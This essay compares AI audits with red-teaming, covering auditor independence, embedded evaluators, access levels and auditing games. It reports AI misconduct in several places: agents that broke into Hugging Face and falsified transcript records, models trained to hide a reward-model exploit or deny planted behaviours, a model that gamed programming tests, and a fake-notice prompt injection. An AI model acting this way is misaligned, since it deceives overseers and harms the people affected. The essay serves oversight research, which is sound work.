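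**Bias tests without agreed criteria.** The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, describes ProPublica's investigation of a criminal risk tool as an "audit", although the tool's developer rejected ProPublica's measure of fairness. An audit needs stated criteria, but the organisation being audited doesn't have to agree with them. Otherwise, a company could avoid any audit by objecting to the criteria. ProPublica applied a stated measure and reached a conclusion, so its investigation fits the definition fairly well. It was not red-teaming, because ProPublica examined how the tool treated defendants rather than inventing inputs to trick it. Researchers who only report that two groups receive different scores, and leave readers to decide whether that is acceptable, have done an evaluation rather than an audit.

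**"Alignment audits".** Some researchers deliberately give a model a hidden goal and have other people or programs try to discover it. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (2026) is one of several papers that call this auditing. It would be an audit if the criterion were "the model has no goals that its developer didn't intend", but the reasoning is the same as in red-teaming. Finding a hidden goal proves that it exists, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there is none, because the model may have hidden it well.

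The organisers of the DEF CON event fixed 21 challenges in advance, which kept participants from looking for problems that nobody had thought of. Friedler and colleagues report that some participants therefore felt the exercise did not count as red-teaming.

### Where the boundary is a convention

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) defines red-teaming as "a form of AI auditing" in which testers take the attacker's role, but Feffer and colleagues treat audits and red-teaming as separate ways of making a system more transparent. Neither usage is wrong, and no experiment could show which is better.

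Red-teaming can also become more like auditing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teams should look beyond the product to the company's development processes, structure and incentives, and should not treat the exercise as a contest to collect clever attacks. A red team that did all this would gather much of the same evidence as a governance auditor, but it would still differ from an auditor if it had no standard to apply and reported only to the company.

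People can't infer a low failure rate from a few unsuccessful attacks, or rule out a rare failure from a small random sample, whether they call the work an audit or red-teaming.

The same organisation can do both audits and red-teaming, so readers can't tell them apart by who did the work either. METR published an example of each in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined whether Anthropic had made its case that a particular risk was low. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), published two days later, describes an exercise that tested how well OpenAI monitors its own AI agents.

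The review of Anthropic's report is closer to an audit, since it ends in a public judgement on a company's claim. But it was a light audit, as Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. They write that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes in response to its comments but changed none of their conclusions.

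### Can red-teaming replace audits?

People who worry mainly about attackers have a reason to prefer red-teaming. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, concede that testers often learn more about security by attacking a system than by checking it against a fixed list. Penetration testers look for unexpected failures and combine several small weaknesses into a serious one, so their attacks may succeed even against a company that meets every requirement on a list.

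Cotra (2026) raises a deeper doubt about audits in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, at least for the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, writes that AI companies' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. She thinks outsiders should first produce much more evidence by forming hypotheses and testing them creatively, as scientists do, and that industry-wide standards could follow. Red-teaming is one way to do this open-ended work without waiting for a standard, though she does not argue for it in particular.

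She also wants investigators to publish as much evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views. This conflicts with the usual idea of an audit, in which outsiders rely on the conclusion because they can't see the evidence. Cotra argues that if an evaluator publishes only an overall verdict, readers have little way to tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and METR itself withheld its prompts and code from the Hugging Face report. Her approach is less suited to biological-weapons safeguards, because much of the detail about them is unsafe to publish.

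But red-teaming can't cover everything an audit covers. Manheim and colleagues note that an attacker who tampers with a model's training data may leave no visible trace in the finished model, so someone has to examine how the developer collected and handled the data. Friedler and colleagues warn against using red-teaming as a seal of approval, because testers can only judge the responses to the tests they ran. They also consider red-teaming less effective than other methods for problems that depend on how people use a system in society, and they recommend using it alongside external audits, impact assessments and public consultation.

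Cotra's argument is strong for the newest and least understood risks, but many important questions are already specific enough to audit. Pellam's hospital can set a maximum leak rate, and an auditor can sample emails to check whether the actual rate is below it. The hospital would learn much less from a list of attacks that Pellam has since blocked.

### Can audits replace red-teaming?

An audit can include red-teaming, so a thorough audit might seem to make a separate red-teaming exercise unnecessary. The auditor could choose the threat, select the testers, and compare their results with logs and interviews. The developer would also find it harder to ignore findings in a report that its customers read.

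The main difficulty with audits is that auditors tend to examine what the criteria cover. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Manheim and colleagues write that no one auditing the underlying model for its existing uses had foreseen or tested for this. Open-ended exploration gives testers a better chance of noticing such a possibility, although success is far from certain. OpenAI did not predict programs like AutoGPT either, even though its evaluations at the time were very flexible and included continuous monitoring.

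Timing is another reason to keep a separate red team. Pellam's engineers need to hear about the fake server notice while they are still designing the assistant, and they may want someone to attack each new version the same week. An auditor who arrives shortly before launch can report the weakness, but by then the engineers may have built half the product around the feature that causes it.

An audit that includes red-teaming can therefore replace a single red-teaming exercise before release, but not the attacks that engineers need throughout development. Without an audit, even a very good red team can't tell the hospital how often the assistant leaks documents in ordinary use, or whether that rate is acceptable. To do so, it would have to conduct an audit itself by taking a representative sample and judging the result against a standard.

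## Who should conduct audits, and who should red-team?

A developer can choose red-teamers mainly for their skill and variety, since outsiders can check a successful attack for themselves. An auditor must also have no stake in the result, because outsiders usually have to trust the auditor's conclusion.

Variety among testers matters because similar people tend to miss the same things. Suppose ten testers each have a 20 percent chance of finding a particular flaw in Pellam's email assistant. If they work in different ways, so that their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. If they all try the same attacks, that chance stays close to 20 percent.

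But nobody can check an attack that a red team never tried or never reported. Pellam's own testers might go easy on a feature their manager is proud of, or find a flaw and keep it quiet. A hired team that hopes for another contract has similar reasons to hold back. If Pellam wants customers to be reassured when a red team finds nothing, it needs testers who are about as independent as an auditor.

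### Who pays the auditor

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, roughly $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A partner who refused to sign the accounts would have risked the consulting income as well as the audit fee, though this doesn't prove that Andersen's partners approved them for the money. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, and it created a board, the PCAOB, to inspect audit firms. Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

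A simple model shows what such rules can change. An auditor who cares only about money does better by hiding a problem if

*q* × *V* > *d* × *P*

*V* is the profit the auditor expects from the client's future business, and *q* is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing that business. *d* is the chance that someone exposes a false report, and *P* is what exposure would cost the auditor.

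Suppose Pellam's future business is worth $5 million to its auditor, and an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points. An honest unfavourable report then costs the auditor $2 million on average. If a false report has a 5 percent chance of being exposed and the penalty is $20 million, lying costs only $1 million on average, so the auditor has a reason to lie. A ban on consulting reduces the value of the future business, and inspections of auditors' work raise the chance of exposure. If somebody other than Pellam picks and pays the auditor, an unfavourable report adds almost nothing to the chance of losing that business.

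### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested changes of this kind in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India. The state already required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Control factories went on hiring their own auditors. For the treatment factories, the researchers changed the system:

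- They assigned auditors to factories at random, so that no factory could pick a lenient one.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of each auditor's measurements soon afterwards, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for readings that agreed with the back-checks.

The researchers also took their own readings at control factories and found that the ordinary system had largely failed. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but about 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

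Auditors in the treatment group were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited also polluted less, by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely pollution varied between factories). The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

The experiment is unusually strong evidence because it randomly selected which factories got the new system. But that system combined random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. The auditors' reports also went to a regulator that could punish polluters. Honest reports might have changed much less if the factories could have ignored them.

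### What carries over to AI

The main lesson for AI is that an auditor's honesty can depend heavily on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor. Frontier developers usually choose their own evaluators. Even if a non-profit evaluator takes no fee, a developer that dislikes its report can refuse it access next time.

Back-checks might be easier in AI. A factory's emissions change from hour to hour, but Pellam can keep a copy of the exact model and filter that its auditor tested, so a second team could rerun a sample of the tests. This would work well for checking the block rate, but much less well for checking a judgement about whether Pellam's managers would act on a warning.

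Random assignment is harder, because it needs a large pool of qualified auditors. If only three organisations can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, Pellam has a good chance of getting the one it would have picked. An auditor may also need months to learn how a frontier developer works, and would have to start again after each reassignment. Gujarat's auditors measured known pollutants with standard instruments and compared the readings with numerical limits, but many of the most important questions about AI have no accepted test or limit. A developer that has volunteered for an audit can also turn down the auditor assigned to it.

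Some current proposals use parts of the Gujarat system. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would keep developers from seeking out a lenient evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also want a waiting period before an auditor joins a developer they could have audited, or a developer's employee joins an audit firm. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the developers they audit.

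### Internal departments, firms, non-profits and governments

No type of auditor is best at everything. The comparison in the table draws partly on *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, which studied how nine high-risk industries divide auditing between governments and private organisations.

| Auditor | Main strength | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit department | Daily access to staff and records | Works for the company it audits | Finding problems early and telling the board |
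| Private firm | Can expand as demand grows | Wants the client to hire it again | Established checks of governance and security |
| Non-profit evaluator | Specialist knowledge and no shareholders | Small staff; relies on developers for access | New risks that have no standard test |
| Government institute | Security clearances, and no need to please a client | Slow to hire; open to political pressure | Tests that involve dangerous or secret information |

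An internal audit department is separate from the teams that build and test models. Gomez and colleagues describe it as reporting directly to the board, not to the managers whose work it checks. Its head, the chief audit executive, proposes which parts of the company to review, and the board approves the plan. At Pellam, such an executive could have asked why a manager approved the looser filter eleven days late, and told the board without needing anyone's permission. Internal audit dates back to the 1930s and is standard at banks and listed companies. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone at frontier developers provided this kind of assurance across the whole organisation.

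A company can staff its audit department with its own employees, outsource the work entirely, or employ a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues lean toward the third option. The chief audit executive can see the most sensitive material and decide which specialists need which parts of it, so fewer outsiders handle secrets. The specialists add technical skill and some credibility.

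The arrangement relies on the board being willing to overrule management. Gomez and colleagues cite Schuett's earlier warning that internal auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies. If Pellam's founder controls its board, reporting to the board gives the auditor little protection. Internal auditors also write for the board instead of the public, so the hospital would still need an outside auditor.

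### Private auditors or government auditors?

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, under public oversight, because they doubt that governments have enough staff or can move quickly enough. To hold these auditors accountable, they propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit body would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

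Stein and colleagues argue for more direct government involvement. They studied nine cases, including aircraft certification, medical software, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio devices and company accounts. Government bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe or poorly understood, where checking was expensive, and where auditors needed sensitive information. They also tended to do more in industries with few companies, because there were fewer audits to do. Nuclear cybersecurity and aviation are examples. Private bodies do most of the auditing of radio devices, which are numerous, comparatively harmless and easy to test.

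Frontier AI has few developers and poorly understood risks, which makes it more like aviation than radios. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that governments, or experts they appoint, participate directly in gray-box and white-box tests for critical dangers such as weapons. Private auditors under public oversight could handle governance audits, most security audits and routine black-box tests. At Pellam, a government team would test what information the unfiltered model can provide about pathogens, and a private firm would check who can stop a release.

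A government would need many specialists to audit AI models itself. Stein and colleagues think that auditing one model for a single threat might take up to a dozen auditors. At that rate, testing one model from each of five developers for four threats at once would take up to 240. Their own rough estimate for a jurisdiction as large as the United States, based on the size of the industry in 2024, is also in the hundreds. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, which shows that a government can recruit such specialists, though not yet in the numbers these estimates call for.

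Stein and colleagues describe how industries divide the work but do not measure which arrangement produces better audits. They assume that an arrangement works well if it suits the industry's conditions. The FAA's failure to catch the fault in the 737 MAX shows the weakness of that assumption.

Governments can have conflicts of interest as well. A government that uses Pellam's model in its armed forces, or wants Pellam to beat foreign rivals, may not welcome a finding that delays the next version. Private auditors have different conflicts, which is a reason to use both public and private auditors. Stein and colleagues also want public bodies to see the evidence that private auditors collect, and they cite Enron as a warning that private auditors may not voluntarily share what they know. In several of the industries they studied, officials learned enough from continued access to write clearer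 guidelines, and private auditors could later take over some of the work.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the development of more capable models. As a first step, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each frontier developer host embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other developers. According to Krywko in *Scientific American*, the evaluators would have about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

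Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in to argue that an audit at release comes too late and that evaluators should be embedded in AI companies. It adds that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which evaluators can judge more easily from inside. Apollo does this work itself, so it stands to gain if developers accept the argument.

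Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators who worked in a company's offices would go to staff drinks on Fridays and make friends with the people they were supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also wants auditors to have access to staff, which would be harder if they worked elsewhere.

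The other main objection concerned redaction. Amodei wanted Anthropic to keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not to remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Chiodo thought a company that reserved such a right in its first proposal had "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards predicted that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

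Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is weak because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Amodei had named METR as a possible evaluator, but Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thought the independence rules for accountants would probably have disqualified METR. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

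The companies have since settled some of the terms. In October, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted significant control over publication because they were worried about trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic announced METR's access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the six employees had desks and company equipment, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions.

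The first major result came in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

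This answers only part of the objection. Readers know that Anthropic withheld evidence and roughly what it concerned, which is much better than removing it without notice, but they still can't judge whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly. Edwards was right that commercial interests would affect what the public saw, even if Anthropic had a good reason to keep the details from competitors.

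OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors contain a further restriction. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. So an engineer could tell Apollo about a skipped test, and readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm an employee's account. Goodfire, another of the four, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

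How auditors should be paid remains unsettled. In September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Anthropic would pay for the work directly, even though the company said pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which makes it partly a second-party auditor. Unlike Andersen at Enron, Accenture buys from the company it evaluates, but in both cases a harsh report could damage the auditor's business relationship with the auditee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

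A law could remove some of these weaknesses by making access compulsory and taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for American legislation. Compulsory access would stop a company from removing an evaluator after a bad report. It would not stop evaluators from becoming friendly with company staff over Friday drinks. That risk calls for other measures, such as rotating evaluators and having colleagues outside the company review their work.

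### Choosing a red team

An in-house red team can attack every new build, read the source code, and sit with the engineers while they fix a flaw. But its members often share the engineers' assumptions about how people will use the product. Pellam's staff, for example, might never think of a fake notice from a mail server, because they know their own server doesn't send such messages.

Hired specialists can use attacks they have seen work on other companies' products. But the developer decides how long they have and what they can access, so a restrictive contract can keep even a skilled team from testing the weakest part of a system. Government testers are most useful for threats that governments know more about than companies do. Officials with security clearances can compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons, which Pellam's biologists could not do.

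*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* cites research showing that ordinary users find failures that experts overlook, especially ones that arise only in particular contexts. For example, a nurse might see that Pellam's assistant confuses two abbreviations common on her ward, which a security expert would probably miss. Companies have used this kind of knowledge since at least 2021, when Twitter offered rewards to outsiders who found bias in the software that cropped its users' pictures. Public testing is a poor way to check whether a model will help someone make biological weapons, because a successful participant would end up with dangerous instructions.

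AI tools can make inexperienced testers more effective. The same study asked 71 people to attack a shopping chatbot both with and without AI assistance. Assistance raised the average attack success rate from 4.0 to 14.2 percent, and individual testers tried a wider range of attacks. But the AI's suggestions sometimes narrowed what a tester tried next, and testers often accepted, with little change, its judgement of whether an answer was a failure. A large group of volunteers who all follow the same assistant's suggestions may therefore add less variety than you would expect from a group that size.

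A sensible plan for Pellam would be to use its own testers every week and bring in specialists before a release. It could ask a government institute to test whether its model gives help with weapons, and offer the public rewards for finding other failures. Someone outside the product team should receive all the results, so that a manager with a launch date can't hide unfavorable ones.

### Safe harbours for outside testers

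Outsiders who test a product without an invitation take a legal risk. The developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to get around the product's safeguards, which make up most of red-teaming. The developer may close the tester's account or sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also makes some unauthorised access to computers a crime. Researchers who worry about these risks may test only the products of companies that seem friendly, or may not report the flaws they find.

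A safe harbour is a promise of protection for testers who follow certain rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers for two kinds. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue people for good-faith safety research, and a technical one would commit it not to suspend their accounts for that research. Each is of limited use alone, since a researcher who is protected from lawsuits still can't do much with a suspended account.

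The rules usually require testers to avoid harming anyone, leave other people's data alone, and report flaws privately so that the developer has time to fix them. Suppose an outsider discovers the fake-notice attack on Pellam's assistant. She should be protected if she tries it on two accounts of her own and reports it to Pellam, but not if she uses it to read the hospital's mail, whatever her intentions.

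Criminals could also claim to be researchers. A developer can reduce this risk by asking testers to register, or by letting universities vouch for them. But if Pellam alone decides who counts as a researcher, it can exclude its critics, so an independent body should at least hear appeals.

A company's promise also binds only that company. Pellam can agree not to sue, but it can't stop a customer from suing or a prosecutor from bringing charges. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and it covers research into security flaws, which may not include testing whether a chatbot treats two groups of patients differently.

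Brundage and colleagues want both lawmakers and developers to create safe harbours for auditors as well as researchers. These protections would cover only auditors who follow established good practice, and victims would still have someone to hold responsible. For instance, an auditor who carelessly leaked Pellam's unfiltered model should still be liable for the damage. Pellam should also remain liable for a flaw that it knew about and left in place, even if an outside tester found it.

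## How much access does an auditor need, and can the audit be misled?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, which is limited to inputs and outputs. An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and the result depends on those guesses. The auditor also can't examine the system's parts separately. If Pellam's chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused it or the filter blocked it. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those particular answers without fixing the underlying fault.

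With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures by calculation instead of guesswork. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to find out whether it has a dangerous ability it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documents, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. These help an auditor trace a fault to its cause.

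Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call black-box access the necessary minimum. It provides evidence about the specific system under audit, works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. They leave open which audits need more access, so their view is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues.

### Why companies resist

Developers give three main reasons for limiting access: their methods and data are trade secrets, their logs contain customers' private conversations, and a model's weights could be stolen from anyone able to copy them. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that outsiders have used even ordinary queries to extract training data and to train imitations of leading models.

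Companies have also argued that auditors don't need to see inside. In 2021, while lobbying over the draft EU AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. (Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models and would benefit from deeper access.)

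One proposed compromise would let the auditor run any test on the model but not copy its weights. The developer could provide this access through a restricted software interface or in a secure room, with a contract to protect confidential information. This would address most of the risk of theft but would protect trade secrets less well, because an auditor who learns how a company trains its models will still know it after the audit.

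For now, access usually depends on the company's consent. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. An auditor who has to negotiate access needs to know which kinds to insist on.

### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues, whose paper appeared on 25 November, tried to measure this. In place of a human auditor they used a probe, a small neural network that learns from labelled examples to answer an audit question. They varied three resources:

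- **Access** is how much of the model the probe can see. It starts with the model's final answer, then adds the scores or probabilities behind that answer, then the model's hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), beginning with the one nearest the output.
- **Data** is the number of queries the auditor can make.
- **Compute** is the auditor's computing power, measured by the number of parameters in the probe.

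They ran each combination 64 times on each of three audit tasks.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated evidence | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | How far apart are the model's average decisions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real response, or its response to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
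| Queries allowed | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | From 100 up to 3,000 for each model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | Access to one hidden layer, then data |

The small classifiers are programs that take five numbers about a case and output yes or no. Goyal and colleagues trained them on artificial data, so the researchers knew the correct answer to each audit question.

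Access reduced the average error in the estimated fairness gap by only 0.01 to 0.03, where a gap of 1 means that the model gives everyone in one group a positive decision and everyone in the other a negative one. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10.

Basic statistics explains why queries matter so much. Suppose a hiring tool approves 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another. An auditor tests *n* randomly chosen applicants, half from each group, and compares the two approval rates. The typical error in the measured gap is

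√(0.24 ÷ (*n*/2) + 0.24 ÷ (*n*/2)) = √(0.96 ÷ *n*)

where 0.24 is 0.6 × 0.4, the variance of a yes-or-no decision at either rate. With 4 applicants, the typical error is 49 percentage points, far larger than the gap itself. With 100 applicants, it is about 10 points. The gap is a fact about the tool's outputs, so looking inside the tool adds little.

**Manipulated evidence.** In this task, the developer sometimes passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

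A probe given only the final yes or no scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or number of queries. Access to the number behind the answer raised the score by 0.08 on average, and access to the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. Full access therefore brought the average to roughly 0.69, which is much better than guessing but would still let a lot of false evidence through.

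The researchers used existing transcripts in which language models answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions.

Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer and 3,000 transcripts, the probe scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

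### The exchange rate

Goyal and colleagues then looked for combinations of resources that produce equally good audits. If deep access with few queries produces as good an audit as shallow access with many queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other. Goyal and colleagues call the terms of that trade an exchange rate.

In lie detection, 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer gave an average score of 0.92, while 3,000 transcripts without access to any hidden layers gave 0.90. A developer could therefore withhold that layer, provide thirty times as many transcripts, and still leave the auditor slightly worse off. In the manipulation task, no number of queries could make up for seeing only the final answers. In the fairness task, however, an auditor could replace nearly all access to the model's internals with a modest number of extra queries.

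An auditor and a developer can therefore negotiate over access. If Pellam sold a hiring tool and wanted to keep the tool's internals private, an auditor measuring a fairness gap could reasonably accept more queries instead of access to them. But the auditor would also need some assurance that Pellam was reporting the tool's real answers, and the manipulation results suggest that more answers from Pellam wouldn't provide it.

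The numbers shouldn't go into a contract or a law. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, which are very different from a frontier model. Researchers trained the fairness probe on 1,155 other models whose gaps they already knew, whereas Pellam's auditor would have one model and no known gaps to train on. The contour charts also show the best of the 64 runs, so a typical run would do worse.

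The lie detector also worked poorly on kinds of lies it hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. On one new kind, it was close to guessing for two of the models tested. More training examples often made it worse at detecting new kinds of lies, probably because it had learned the peculiarities of one kind. A real auditor doesn't know in advance how a model might lie, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure.

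The experiment doesn't settle the argument about white-box audits either. Goyal and colleagues tested probes that used hidden layers, but not audits that used weights, training data or internal documents, or that fine-tuned the models. Casper and colleagues consider these untested kinds of access among the most valuable.

### Auditing games

Researchers have also tested access by giving a model a secret objective and asking auditors to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a replica for others to practise on (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

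Three of the four teams found the objective, and the team that could only send queries did not. According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the weights and training data made the objective possible to find. This supports the case for deeper access, but only one team worked with query access alone, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The result also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

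A game with human teams is hard to repeat because the players already know the secret they would be searching for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI investigator and used 56 models instead of one. They planted 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, using two training methods and two ways of teaching the models not to admit to the behaviours.

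The investigator, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. The researchers added one tool at a time and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool. The agent ended each run by listing ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, 35.5 percent of runs succeeded.

The three best tools raised this to between 52 and 58 percent. All three used a second AI model to write many varied prompts for the agent, and all were black-box, meaning the agent saw only outputs. But they relied on prompting methods that an ordinary chat window doesn't offer, so an outside auditor would still need the developer to allow them.

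White-box tools helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with them than with chat alone. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind helped much, and the best one beat chat by only 2.1 points.

The researchers found that the agent often ignored a useful tool, followed a false lead or misread a good clue. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code designed only to pass the tests. A white-box tool picked up signals about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

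AuditBench therefore shows that this investigator couldn't make good use of a model's internals, which may still be informative. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even at the time, and stronger ones may do better. The human teams in the earlier game also had training data, which AuditBench's tools didn't provide and which may have mattered more than the weights. Both experiments used deliberately planted behaviours, and a fault that develops by itself during training may leave fainter traces.

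### When the evidence is unrepresentative

In these games, the auditors at least knew they were looking at the right model. In a real audit, the company chooses much of what the auditor sees, and it can mislead the auditor by supplying evidence that doesn't represent the system. It may do this on purpose, as in the manipulation task, or by accident. Suppose Pellam's staff give the auditor 5,000 conversations in which its chatbot behaved well, all picked from those that customers had rated highly. Every transcript would be genuine, but the auditor would learn very little about the conversations that went wrong.

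An auditor can guard against this by drawing the sample from the full records or by checking the company's selection against an independent source. METR did the latter in August when it investigated the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI first supplied about 285 agent transcripts, which its staff had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR said in its drafts that this selection was incomplete, and OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which were also in the first set.

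To check the larger set, METR took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that agents in its collection had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. METR found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. These were small, obvious experiments, but METR couldn't rule out that some agents had altered records without leaving a trace.

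### Three people, six days and seven questions

The same investigation shows how restricted access can be even when a company cooperates. The investigators, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, first agreed with OpenAI on two days at its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, for a total of six days.

They agreed in advance on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also set the range of dates. Several other matters were out of scope:

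- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach had spread
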